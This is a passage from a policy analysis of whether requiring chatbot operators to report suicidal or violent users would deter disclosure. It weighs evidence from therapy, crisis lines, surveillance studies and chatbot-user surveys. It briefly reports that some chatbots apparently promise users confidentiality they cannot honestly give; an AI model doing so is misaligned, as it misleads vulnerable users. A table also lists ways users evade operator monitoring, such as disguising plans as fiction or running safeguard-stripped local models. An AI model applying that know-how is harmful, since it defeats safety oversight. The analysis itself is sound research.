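German therapists may break confidentiality when there is an acute danger of a serious crime (König, 2025, *The German 'Dunkelfeld' Approach*). Germany therefore protects admissions about the past but lets therapists decide whether to disclose imminent danger. People have kept coming to therapy under this arrangement, so an exception for acute danger does not necessarily drive patients away, even when they have a great deal to hide.

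König also doubts that the program needs to guarantee anonymity, because all the patients at a similar Swiss clinic voluntarily gave their personal details. Beier, von Heyden and colleagues replied in *Preventing Child Sexual Abuse in the 'Dunkelfeld'* (2025) that the Swiss clinic is unrepresentative and that anonymity remains important when people first make contact. Both could be right, because someone might refuse to give their name to a stranger on a helpline but give it to a therapist a few weeks later.

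The program's success at getting men to talk does not show that it prevents abuse. Two of the 26 men who had abused children before treatment did so again during the follow-up, which averaged about six years. Among those who had used abuse images, 89% used them again, though the images were less severe. The follow-up had no control group. An earlier study did, but Mokros and Banse's 2019 reanalysis of its data found no significant difference between treated men and men on the waiting list. A randomized trial is under way as part of an outside evaluation due to end in 2026. Until the results are out, the argument for confidentiality is weaker than it might seem, because deterring men from talking does less harm if treatment prevents little abuse.

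### Treatment under a reporting duty in Canada

The best evidence that people will seek this kind of help even where therapists must report comes from Talking for Change, a Canadian program for adults who are attracted to children or worry that they might abuse a child. The program is not anonymous, and Canadian provinces require therapists to report suspected child abuse. *A Feasibility Study of a Canadian Child Sexual Abuse Perpetration Prevention Program* (Stephens, McPhail and colleagues, 2026) reports that 162 people were referred between August 2021 and September 2024, 104 of whom had referred themselves. Referrals rose from 45 in 2022 to 73 in the first nine months of 2024.

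Staff explained the limits of confidentiality in a screening call, and people might have backed out at that point. Of the 141 people who had the call, 33 went no further. At least 18 of them were ineligible because of their legal situation, so at most 15 could have withdrawn over the reporting rules. These figures don't count people who never made contact. Clients who completed the program recalled fear and mistrust, and one described "a bit of paranoia" about who would receive the form.

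The Canadian duty is also narrower in practice than Maryland's was. Therapists usually did not have to report a client's past use of abuse images. Most of the offenses clients disclosed were not reportable either, for example because the victim was now an adult and no child was at risk.

What clients admitted to in the two countries differs in a revealing way:

| | Canada: 40 clients | Germany: 56 former clients |
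|---|---|---|
| Had sought or used abuse images | 68% | 80% |
| Had sexually abused a child | 10% | 46% |

The two groups gave fairly similar answers about images, which Canadian therapists seldom have to report, but differed greatly on abusing a child, which Canadian therapists may well have to report. One would expect this pattern if Canadian clients were hiding the admission more likely to get them reported, and Stephens and colleagues call their figure conservative because clients may have feared a report.

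However, differences in the clients and in the offenses counted might account for much of the gap. The German men all had a diagnosed disorder and were older, so they had had more time to offend. The Canadian program excluded people with recent legal involvement for a sexual offense. Its 10% covers only undetected offenses involving physical contact, whereas the German figure includes detected offenses and some without contact. The comparison still suggests that a program can attract many clients under a reporting duty and yet hear less about the cases the duty is meant to catch.

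### Survivors of partner violence

Some American laws require reports about victims of violence. Most states require health care workers to report injuries from partner violence, and many treat a child's exposure to such violence as reportable abuse. A report can harm the victim by leading to the partner's revenge, the loss of the family's income or the removal of the children.

*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) analyzed answers from 2,462 adults who were waiting to chat online with the National Domestic Violence Hotline in 2015. Of these, 35% had at some point not asked someone for help because they feared that the person would have to report them, while only 8% had ever been the subject of a report.

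The fear also extended beyond professionals. Survivors named relatives and friends (29%) slightly more often than medical and mental health providers (27.5%) as people they had avoided. In 18 states every adult had to report suspected child abuse, but some survivors elsewhere may have kept quiet because they wrongly believed that relatives and friends had to report it too.

About 15% of the survivors had asked for help from someone who warned them of a duty to report what they said. Of the 341 people who answered the next question, 61% said the warning had changed what they shared. When those survivors explained how, a third described leaving things out or misrepresenting them, and 23% had stopped seeking help, either from that person or altogether. Only 2.5% said the warning had led them to tell everything and set off a report on purpose. Some people do use a reporting duty as a cry for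 help, as Fleming and Maximov predicted in the 1970s, but far more people in this survey held back.

Of the people whose cases were reported, 51% said the report had made things much worse, and 2% said it had made things much better. A correction to the article reduced the number of answers behind these figures from 2,322 to 168. The sample consisted of people who were still looking for help, so it left out anyone whose problem a report had solved. It also left out people too frightened to contact even an anonymous hotline.

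A Norwegian study found nearly the opposite. Vølstad, Douglas and Vatnar (2025), in *Mandatory Reporting of Intimate Partner Violence*, questioned 86 victims, 39 of whom had been through a mandatory report. Of those 39, 64% felt better off overall, and only 18% had lost trust in the help services. Norwegian law requires people to avert severe or persistent partner violence but lets them do so without telling the police, so it is closer to a duty to protect than to a strict duty to report. Also, 33 of the 39 victims had agreed to at least one of the reports about them, much as some *Tarasoff* patients took part in warning the victim.

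The Norwegian researchers recruited victims through shelters, the police and treatment offices, so they could not reach people who had stayed away from those services. Their results are compatible with a duty that helps most of the people it identifies but deters others from coming forward. They also describe a survey of 388 shelter residents in Kentucky, where about 60% said that knowing about the reporting law would have made them less likely to go to a therapist, and 39% said the same about a domestic violence program. Many would apparently still have sought help, but from a place they expected to be more useful or safer.

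### Crisis lines that may send the police

Callers to a suicide crisis line face a risk much like the one a reporting duty would create for suicidal chatbot users. The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the main American service, allows counselors to send emergency services without a caller's consent if they believe the caller is in immediate danger and cannot agree on a safer plan. In many places, this means police come to the door.

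The Lifeline emphasizes that fewer than 2% of contacts involve emergency services, and that some of those callers agree to the help. But counselors are much more likely to send emergency services for people who disclose the most. *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Who Are at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (Madelyn Gould and colleagues, 2016) examined reports on 491 callers whom counselors judged to be at imminent risk. In about a quarter of these calls, the counselors sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation. A caller with a plan and the means to carry it out therefore has more reason to fear the police than the overall figure suggests, and can avoid them by denying the plan or hanging up.

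It is unclear how many callers do this. Use of the Lifeline has grown since it adopted the number 988 in 2022, so the policy has not driven callers away in general. But the new number was easier to remember and was widely publicized, which could hide the loss of a smaller group. Trans Lifeline, a peer-run service for transgender people, promises not to call emergency services without consent. Comparing what callers tell the two services would be informative, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

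### New York's SAFE Act

New York passed the SAFE Act in January 2013, a month after the Sandy Hook school shooting. It requires mental health professionals to report patients who are likely to seriously harm themselves or others. Officials can then use the report to take away the patient's gun license and guns. Unlike most duty-to-warn laws, the act covers suicide and applies even when the patient has not threatened an identifiable person.

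Reports under the act had put about 75,000 people in the state's database by early 2018, according to MDedge's *Mental health reporting laws* (2018). Few of them seem to have had a gun permit to lose. In October 2014, when the database held about 34,500 people, the *New York Times* reported that fewer than 300 of them had one.

Critics expected patients to react badly. In MDedge's *State-mandated reporting and gun control*, a psychiatrist warned that delusional patients would have one more reason to distrust psychiatrists, and that the act might increase both suicide and violence. Neither article offers data on whether patients became less open. The size of the database shows that professionals kept finding people to report, so patients did not stop disclosing as completely as in Maryland. It cannot show how many hid their thoughts, because nobody knows how many reports there would have been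 if every patient had spoken freely.

Gun owners had the most to lose from being in the database, and they are also the patients whose silence would be most dangerous. Many other patients may never have heard of the database, and being in it would have had little practical effect on them. Researchers could look for an effect on disclosure by comparing what gun owners told clinicians before and after 2013, in New York and in states that did not change their laws.

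### Wikipedia and Google after the Snowden revelations

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked from the US National Security Agency. One program they revealed, PRISM, collected data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance had been going on for years, so the main change that month was that the public learned about it. The episode is therefore a useful test of how people react to learning that the government may be watching them online.

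In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared monthly page views before and after the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance, using data from January 2012 to August 2014. Views fell by roughly 20%. Traffic had been rising before the revelations and declined afterward, which suggests that the effect lasted at least a year. Penney did not find the same pattern in groups of articles on less sensitive subjects.

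Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014. They had people rate how likely each search term was to get the user into trouble with the US government or embarrass the user in front of others, then tracked the terms' popularity on Google in the United States and other countries. Searches for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government fell by a few percent relative to others. In a later version covering 41 countries, searches fell most for terms that were sensitive in both ways. Health searches accounted for part of the decline, so people with nothing criminal to hide had apparently become more careful about private matters too.

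In both studies, it is hard to separate fear from changes in the news. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, two months before the revelations, would have increased interest in terrorism, and some of the later decline could be that interest fading. Wikipedia's public traffic counts at the time also left out its mobile site, and readers were moving to it. This could have contributed to a gradual decline, but it would affect most subjects and would not explain a sudden drop. Google published only an index of relative popularity, so Marthews and Tucker could not count the missing searches. Some users may also have asked the same questions on another search engine.

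Even at face value, the Wikipedia result means that about four in five views of these articles continued despite widely reported news about surveillance. Most of those readers were probably students, journalists and curious people, who faced almost no risk and could easily skip an article. The studies show that publicity can change what some people type or read even when the law and the surveillance stay the same, but they cannot show what people planning violence did.

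## What chatbot users say and do

Many people tell chatbots that they are suicidal, although operators can read the conversations and already refer some users to the police. Surveys and interviews suggest this is partly because many users want to avoid other people's reactions, and some wrongly believe that the law protects their chats. There is much less evidence about users who intend violence, or about how users would react to a reporting duty.

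### How many users disclose intent

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, and ChatGPT has hundreds of millions. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a broader category that includes thoughts without a plan.

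Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the results considerably, and that its software can't find most of the real cases without some false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one harmless user in a thousand, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. It also misses some suicidal users.

OpenAI's estimate doesn't show what share of suicidal users disclose their thoughts. It can't be compared directly with the general survey used in *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure*, where about 5% of adults had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, because the survey included passing thoughts, while OpenAI counted signs of planning or intent in a single week.

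OpenAI's estimates did not cover violent intent, which is probably harder to count because it is easily confused with fiction and venting. The company reported about 200 users in the third quarter of 2026, which may be a small fraction of those who wrote about killing someone.

Estimates also depend heavily on what researchers count. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. In 0.21% of them, a real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem. The share rose to 4.9% when the researchers included every conversation that touched on mental health. Much of that higher figure may be error, because in a check against human reviewers, the classifier wrongly flagged about 5% of the conversations that were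 not about mental health. The same error rate across the whole collection would produce nearly 5% by itself.

Neither percentage measures suicidal or violent intent. The users in the collection had also agreed to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT, so anyone with such intent had good reason to discuss it elsewhere.

Surveys find that people commonly use chatbots for less urgent problems. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI have used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that nearly a fifth of the 1,009 people it surveyed, aged 12 to 21, had asked a chatbot for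 mental health advice. Most of these people probably never mention suicide, but they could still become warier if they heard that operators report users to the police.

### Why people confide in a chatbot

Some people tell a chatbot what they tell nobody else. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. If the law had required OpenAI to report her, someone might have reached her in time. But if she had expected a report, she might have hidden her thoughts from ChatGPT as well.

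In the RAND survey, 63% of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had not told family, friends or other trusted people that they were using one, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI*. They may still have talked to those people about the problem they wanted advice on.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on users' reasons for using AI. The researchers used software to search 3.3 million posts from 33 Reddit communities and found 2,008 that seemed to mention both AI and severe distress. They read 230 of these and listed users' reasons for using AI, experiences with it and wishes for how it should behave. Three of the researchers often disagreed on how to label a passage, so the posts are more useful for identifying these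 reasons, experiences and wishes than for estimating how common each one is.

The researchers then turned the list into a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Just over half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71% were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. Participants could choose more than one reason for using AI.

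| Reason for using AI for emotional support | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% |
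| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The last reason is the closest to fear of being reported. One participant who chose it explained that if they were admitted to a hospital, nobody would be available to look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. For someone in that position, a reporting duty would give confiding in a chatbot the same drawback as confiding in a professional. But this fear was rarely the main reason for using AI. Asked for their most important reason, only 5.9% of participants chose either this fear or distrust of the mental health system, while 49% chose a reason to do with other people, such as not wanting to be a burden. The difference is partly due to the questionnaire, which listed four reasons to do with other people and only two about fear or distrust.

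The wish not to burden anyone also matters for a reporting duty, because a police visit is likely to alarm a user's family. An alert to a parent or chosen contact goes directly to someone the user may be trying not to worry. Replacing police reports with such alerts would remove the fear of the police but might not help the 62% who were protecting the people around them.

Chatbots may also attract people who avoid services that report. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), which draws on consultations with clinicians, AI companies and people who had been suicidal, reports that some people in crisis refuse to call a helpline because they fear involuntary commitment. If they turn to chatbots because chatbots seem safer, suicidal chatbot users could react more strongly to a reporting duty than therapy patients, who have already accepted some risk of exposure.

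People who rely entirely on a chatbot for support would lose the most if they stopped confiding in it. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 16% used AI as their only source of mental health support, and 70% of this group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. That is only about 23 people, and it is unclear from the survey whether they used AI in place of other support or because they had none. Among teenagers with a recent major depressive episode, four in ten report receiving no mental health services, according to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, the paper behind the RAND survey.

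Most people with depression or anxiety may still prefer to tell a person. *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues, 2026) asked 58 people with significant symptoms where they would seek help if they had suicidal thoughts. They were less likely to choose a chatbot than to turn to friends and family or professionals. This finding is compatible with the larger survey, which recruited only people who had already turned to a chatbot. It suggests that people who confide in chatbots are a particular group, and that a study of therapy patients may not predict their reactions.

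### How users want a chatbot to respond

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine a user who writes "I'm thinking about killing myself, and part of me wants to do it", and to rank six possible responses. The favorite was to acknowledge what the user had written and then show crisis resources. Participants were divided over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last. This ranking was the study's closest question to the effects of a reporting duty, because it did not ask what would make people stop using a chatbot or how they would react to a report.

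The researchers then calculated how strongly each participant preferred the three responses that offered crisis resources or a human to the three that continued the conversation. The score ranges from −3 to +3, and a positive score means the participant preferred resources or a human.

| Participants | Average score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 |
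| Two or more markers of high risk | +0.07 |

The people at highest risk were almost evenly split between the two approaches, while those at lower risk clearly favored outside help. None of the six responses involved telling the police, or telling anyone else without the user's consent. Someone who dislikes an immediate transfer to a counselor would presumably dislike a police visit more, but the survey did not test this. Respondents were also judging what an imaginary user should get, and they may want something different in a crisis of their own.

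This pattern is a reason to be cautious about polls on reporting. A poll of the general public mostly records the views of people whom no operator would report. They would get any benefit of a reporting duty without risking a visit from the police. Even a large majority in favor would show little about how suicidal or violent users would behave, unless the pollster also asked about suicidal or violent thoughts and published separate results for people who had them.

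A Pew Research Center poll found that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for social and mental health support (Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). General opinions like these don't show how users would respond to a reporting duty. Someone who thinks chatbots hurt these users might want operators to report more of them, or might simply want distressed people to talk to someone else.

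### What users believe about privacy

A reporting duty can frighten users only if it changes what they believe about who sees their chats. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 American adults who used a general-purpose chatbot for mental health support at least once a month. They conducted the interviews in August and September 2024, and left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who were unusually worried about it.

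Kwesi and colleagues found that participants mistakenly believed the rules protecting what patients tell a licensed therapist also protected their chats. Some were thinking of HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of medical information, which applies to health care providers and insurers but generally not to companies like OpenAI. Participants also confused a chatbot's humanlike empathy with humanlike accountability, and valued the privacy of their emotional disclosures less than that of their financial details or location.

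Interviews with 21 people cannot show how many users hold these beliefs, and the interviews took place a year before OpenAI publicized its policy on police referrals. A user who learned that chats had the same protection as therapy might still have reason to hide a plan to kill, because therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality.

Some chatbots may encourage users to believe, mistakenly, that their conversations are confidential. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 47.5% of participants recalled a chatbot promising them confidentiality, and 70% of those who then gave an opinion thought a chatbot should do so. Participants may have misremembered, or read a promise into vaguer reassurance. A chatbot cannot honestly promise confidentiality if its operator scans conversations and refers some users to the police. Many participants seem to want confidentiality but also to be told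 its limits. They rated openness about the limits of privacy as the second most important of seven qualities in a chatbot, after honesty about its uncertainty and limitations.

Most users may not be thinking about privacy. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) sorted posts from two Reddit communities about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction by their main theme. Privacy and control over data was the main theme of only 20 posts, or 1.7%. This figure probably understates concern about privacy, because these communities mostly attract people with other worries and each post could have only one main theme. If few users now think about monitoring, a well-publicized law could change their beliefs considerably.

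How much this matters depends on how many of the chatbot users who would now reveal an intention to kill wrongly believe that nobody else will read it. Suppose 40% of them believe this, and only they would react to a reporting law. More than 60% of that group would have to go silent before the total passed a quarter, the break-even point in the invented example of 100 patients. If 80% held this belief, about 31% of them would be enough. A survey of users' beliefs would therefore narrow the possible effect of a law, even before anyone measured how users react to it.

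### How to measure the effect of reporting

News about OpenAI's policies has not caused users to leave ChatGPT in large numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that consumer use grew across age groups in the first quarter of 2026, when news broke of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and OpenAI's handling of the shooter's account. But total use is far too coarse to measure concealment. If every user who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning had left, the number of weekly users would have fallen by only 0.15%. Users who stayed but wrote less openly would not change that number.

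OpenAI could run a much better test with data it already has, because the policy it announced in August 2025 treated threats to others differently from self-harm. If the policy affected what users disclosed, violent disclosures should have fallen relative to suicidal ones after the announcement. OpenAI would have to run the same detection software on conversations from before and after. Comparing its published rates would not work, because the company was changing both its models and its measurement methods during those months.

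The Tumbler Ridge coverage would be harder to interpret. Readers learned that OpenAI's staff read flagged conversations, but also that they had decided not to report this one, so some users may have come to fear a report while others thought one unlikely. The company's later promise to refer such cases would be easier to interpret, if enough users heard about it.

A randomized experiment would give the clearest answer. Researchers could first ask a large group, anonymously, about recent suicidal and violent thoughts. Some weeks later, they would show each person who reported such thoughts one of several notices, chosen at random, and invite them to talk to a chatbot about how they had been. One notice might say that staff may contact the police about threats to others. Another might say that the law requires staff to report suicidal users too, and a third might describe an alert to a crisis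 service. The researchers would then compare, across the notices, the share of people who told the chatbot about the thoughts they had already reported.

The experiment would need about 680 people with suicidal thoughts per notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the trial with California students (46.5% against 39%). If 5% of adults qualify, comparing two notices would require screening about 27,000 people. A chatbot operator could find participants much more easily, and could show a real notice to users in some places before others.

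Researchers also can't ethically ignore a participant who reveals an imminent danger, so they would have to tell every group that someone might step in. Even the most private condition would then be less private than an ordinary chat, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect of a notice. Few people who intend to kill would volunteer, so the results for violence would mostly come from people who have violent thoughts but no plan. Even so, the experiment would measure what people actually disclose rather than what they say they would disclose.

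### Where a deterred user could go

Chatbot users who fear being reported have several alternatives to staying silent that are easier for them than for therapy patients. Only some of these let the operator still notice the danger.

| Alternative | What an operator can still see | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Using a chatbot without an account | The conversation, but not a name or earlier chats | Almost none |
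| Presenting the intention as fiction | The conversation, with the intention disguised | Less relevant help |
| Switching to another company's chatbot | The conversation, if that company looks | A new service with no record of past chats |
| Running a model on one's own computer | Nothing | Some skill and a suitable computer |

Using a chatbot without logging in is less anonymous than users may think. The operator still receives the text and usually an internet address, which the police may be able to trace with help from the internet provider. But tracing may take too long in an emergency.

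Presenting a plan as fiction is probably the simplest way to hide it. A user can ask for a story about a man who plans to kill his boss, and the operator's reviewers must decide whether the man is a character. This doesn't always work, since OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter for describing scenarios of gun violence. Operators are also getting better at connecting clues from separate chats. In August 2025 OpenAI was still researching how ChatGPT could respond appropriately when someone expressed suicidal intent in one chat and then started another, but it has since added safety summaries that help ChatGPT recognize harmful intent across conversations. Those summaries help little if the user switches to a new account or another service.

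A suicidal user who disguises their intent as a request for a story could also lose a useful response, even though no report was likely. A chatbot that takes the request literally may help with the plot and never ask whether the user is safe.

Switching to another company would matter less if a national law covered every operator than if a court ruled against one. But a small or foreign company might ignore the law, and users could tell one another which services do. The policies of the six large US operators don't help users much in choosing a service, because most of those policies allow disclosure in broad terms.

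Several companies publish models that anyone can download and run on their own computer, where no operator sees the conversation. Such a model may still suggest a crisis line. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) simulated suicidal users' conversations with 17 chatbots, including downloadable models, and every conversation contained a recommendation to seek outside help. But people can modify downloadable models to remove their safeguards. If a reporting law pushed someone planning an attack to use a modified model, that person could have a more cooperative assistant and no operator who could report them.

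Users deterred by a reporting duty might also turn to online forums. Heo and colleagues found that people who were more inclined to seek help from a chatbot for suicidal thoughts were also more inclined to use anonymous online sources, but no more inclined to approach friends, family or professionals. The result is tentative because the study had only 58 participants, and it concerns intentions rather than behavior. It gives little reason to expect that people who stop confiding in chatbots would see a therapist instead.

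Users probably choose among these alternatives according to the effort each takes. Someone planning an attack over several weeks has time to compare services or install a model. A person desperate in the middle of the night is more likely to open the usual app and write openly or leave out the most alarming part. A reporting duty might therefore drive away many careful planners but still lead to reports about people who write on impulse. Its effect on suicidal users would depend more on how many stay in the same chat but stop mentioning suicide, and counts of users or referrals would not show that.

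## Whether operators would turn away or over-report high-risk users

A reporting duty could lead to deaths even if no user hid anything, because operators might protect themselves by shutting out the people most at risk. Some therapists in Washington State did this after a court widened their duty, although therapists rarely lose lawsuits of this kind. An operator could limit its liability by banning or restricting users, ending or refusing conversations, reporting far more people than necessary, or looking for fewer threats. OpenAI already bans users who plan violence, and it has announced that ChatGPT will end conversations that fixate on violence. It took both steps although neither the United States nor Canada legally required it to report threats.

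### Therapists who turned patients away

The most detailed evidence of avoidance comes from the aftermath of *Volk v. DeMeerleer*, the 2016 ruling that made therapists in Washington responsible for protecting anyone an outpatient might foreseeably harm. Kuszler and Price's team surveyed mental health providers the next year, and 217 replied. Half of them had already changed their practice to limit their risk, and 92 described the changes.

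| Change in practice | Share of the 92 providers |
|---|---|
| Less likely to accept high-risk patients | 33% |
| Refused high-risk patients | 28% |
| Kept more detailed records | 9% |
| Revised the form that explains the limits of confidentiality | 9% |
| Called the police more often, or planned to | 8% |
| Stopped practicing, or considered it | 6% |
| Sought involuntary detention more often, or planned to | 3% |

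The first two rows represent about 56 people, or a quarter of respondents. One of them now refused clients who seemed deeply depressed or had a history of suicide attempts, despite having had no bad experiences with such clients. *Volk* concerned danger to other people, so this therapist's reaction went well beyond the ruling. Avoiding high-risk clients could increase suicides as well as homicides.

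Some therapists kept their patients but limited their responsibility for them. One in a small rural community began sending letters that formally ended treatment whenever a client stopped coming regularly. Other providers thought they were asking for fewer details about patients' thoughts than before *Volk*, because a vague answer might force them to act when they saw no real danger. One clinician's hospital told staff to call the police about every patient who had voiced violent thoughts, even those who didn't intend to hurt anyone.

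One organization also reported that patients no longer wanted to talk about their thoughts. Concealment and avoidance can therefore follow the same ruling.

The survey probably overstates how common avoidance was. Therapists who were angry about *Volk* had the most reason to reply, and two of the nine organizations the team approached returned no replies. Kuszler and Price offer the percentages only as a rough guide. One organization estimated that its calls to the officials who decide on emergency commitment had risen by about 50%, but officials in other counties had not noticed an increase.

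The *Volk* rule was also unusually vague. Before it, most providers believed they had to act only when a patient made an actual threat against someone they could reasonably identify, and broadly agreed on how to act. Afterward, many did not know whom they had to protect, when the duty began or what would satisfy it, and refusing the patient was the only clear way to avoid breaching it. A reporting duty with a precise trigger might make operators much less likely to avoid high-risk users.

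Older research also suggests that therapists respond most to a simple instruction. A 1984 study by Daniel Givelber and colleagues, quoted by Rosenhan and colleagues, found that the California court's first ruling, which set a duty to warn, had affected therapists' attitudes, knowledge and behavior far more than the broader duty to protect that replaced it. If operators react similarly, a law that tells them to report will mostly produce reports, even if it also allows gentler steps such as alerting a relative.

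All of this research relies on therapists' self-reports. *Management of Threats of Violence Under California's Duty-to-Protect Statute* noted that no earlier study had directly measured how therapists handled the disclosure of patients' threats. Nobody appears to have counted the patients therapists refused because of a duty to warn, or followed what happened to them.

### Therapists rarely lose in court

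Therapists' fear of liability seems out of proportion to the risk. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) examined 70 appellate cases from 1985 to 2006 in which someone sued a mental health professional or institution over the duty to warn or protect. Defendants won 47 cases, plaintiffs won six, and the courts sent the other 17 back for further litigation. Only four of the six plaintiffs won because a therapist had breached a *Tarasoff* duty.

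Appellate cases leave out settlements and trial verdicts that nobody appealed. Soulier and colleagues checked for these in data from two insurers of psychiatrists, and neither insurer listed *Tarasoff* claims as a category. That makes many hidden payouts unlikely, though an insurer could have recorded some under ordinary negligence.

Some early rulings explain why therapists were afraid. A Delaware court held a state hospital psychiatrist liable for a fatal car accident that a former patient caused five and a half months after discharge, 500 miles away. Later courts were much less demanding, partly because most states had passed statutes that limited the duty. In Washington, no insurer that Kuszler and Price's team contacted had received a claim because of *Volk* in the year after the ruling. That was too early to be conclusive, since one insurer put the average time between an event and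 a claim at more than two years. Still, therapists began refusing patients before any of these insurers had received a claim.

The cases also show that therapists have an incentive not to ask about violence, because a therapist who doesn't ask is less likely to hear the threat that creates the duty. In states with a mandatory duty, the most common reason courts ruled for the defendant, in 28 cases, was that the patient had never told the therapist of a threat against a specific victim. In seven of those cases, the patient had a history of violence toward the victim or a credible motive, which had often been enough for plaintiffs to win before the statutes.

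A clear duty may still protect therapists better than a vague permission. Appellate courts sent back 7 of the 14 cases from states with a discretionary duty, compared with 10 of the 51 from states with a mandatory one, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Soulier and colleagues suggest that discretion may leave courts more room to find a therapist liable. A therapist with a mandatory duty can give the warning the statute requires and keep treating the patient.

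An Iowa case is especially relevant to operators that publish their referral policies. A hospital had promised to warn a patient's family before discharging him but didn't, and he killed a family member. The court declined to impose a *Tarasoff* duty but held the hospital liable for breaking its promise. British Columbia makes a similar claim against OpenAI.

Operators have better reason than most therapists to worry about lawsuits. Hardly any of the California therapists surveyed in 1987 had been sued under *Tarasoff*, while OpenAI faces dozens of cases over Tumbler Ridge alone. An operator's reaction also matters more than any one therapist's. A patient refused by one therapist may find another, but a change to ChatGPT's rules affects hundreds of millions of people.

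### Banning users and ending conversations

OpenAI said in April 2026 that when it concludes someone has used ChatGPT to plan violence, it aims to close the account immediately. It also bans the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. These bans do not always work. For example, the Tumbler Ridge shooter had a second account.

A ban may stop a user from getting help with an attack, but it also stops the operator from seeing what the user is planning. It alerts the user without warning the police or the intended victim. A reporting duty could help by requiring a report along with the ban. It could also make matters worse if operators banned users at the first sign of trouble, before those users had written anything reportable.

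Ending a conversation early could serve the same purpose. On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that it might temporarily pause accounts after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT* (2026). If the software ends a chat when a user first mentions hating a coworker, the user can't go on to mention having a gun. The operator then has less to report, as does a therapist who asks fewer questions.

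OpenAI presents the change as a way to intervene earlier, and it may work that way for some users. Someone working themselves into a rage might calm down when the chatbot stops responding. But the people who dwell on violence in a chat also include crime victims, people with obsessive fears of hurting someone, and people who want to be talked out of violence. An abrupt ending could leave them feeling rejected. OpenAI has not published evidence on how users react, though a trial could fairly easily compare ending the chat with directing the user to a counselor.

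The same announcement included limits on what ChatGPT will tell people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) lists several:

| Users affected | New limit |
|---|---|
| Everyone | Less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them |
| People whose recent chats show warning signs of violence | More cautious answers on subjects that someone could misuse |
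| Teenagers, even with no sign of violent intent | Less practical information about weapons and security systems |

These limits restrict information, but teenagers can still ask ChatGPT for support or for help calming a violent situation. The limits may therefore prevent some harm with little downside for users in distress, and an operator could adopt them whether or not it had to report anyone.

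The limits for teenagers also affect some adults, because OpenAI's software has to guess users' ages. Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the teen version starts automatically when ChatGPT knows or suspects that a user is a teenager. Adults mistaken for teenagers can prove their age through an outside verification company, but some may object to identifying themselves, particularly if they use a chatbot because it feels anonymous.

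Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and companions, barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025, after families had sued it over teenagers' deaths. This is the clearest example of an operator turning away a whole group of users. Most of them were probably at no particular risk, and some had presumably been confiding in a character about problems they had told nobody else.

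Commercial interest limits how many people an operator will exclude. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers from AI until adulthood to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18. An operator that wants teenagers as customers has a strong reason not to ban them all. But high-risk users are such a small share of ChatGPT's users that OpenAI could restrict all of them with little loss of revenue.

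### A million false alarms

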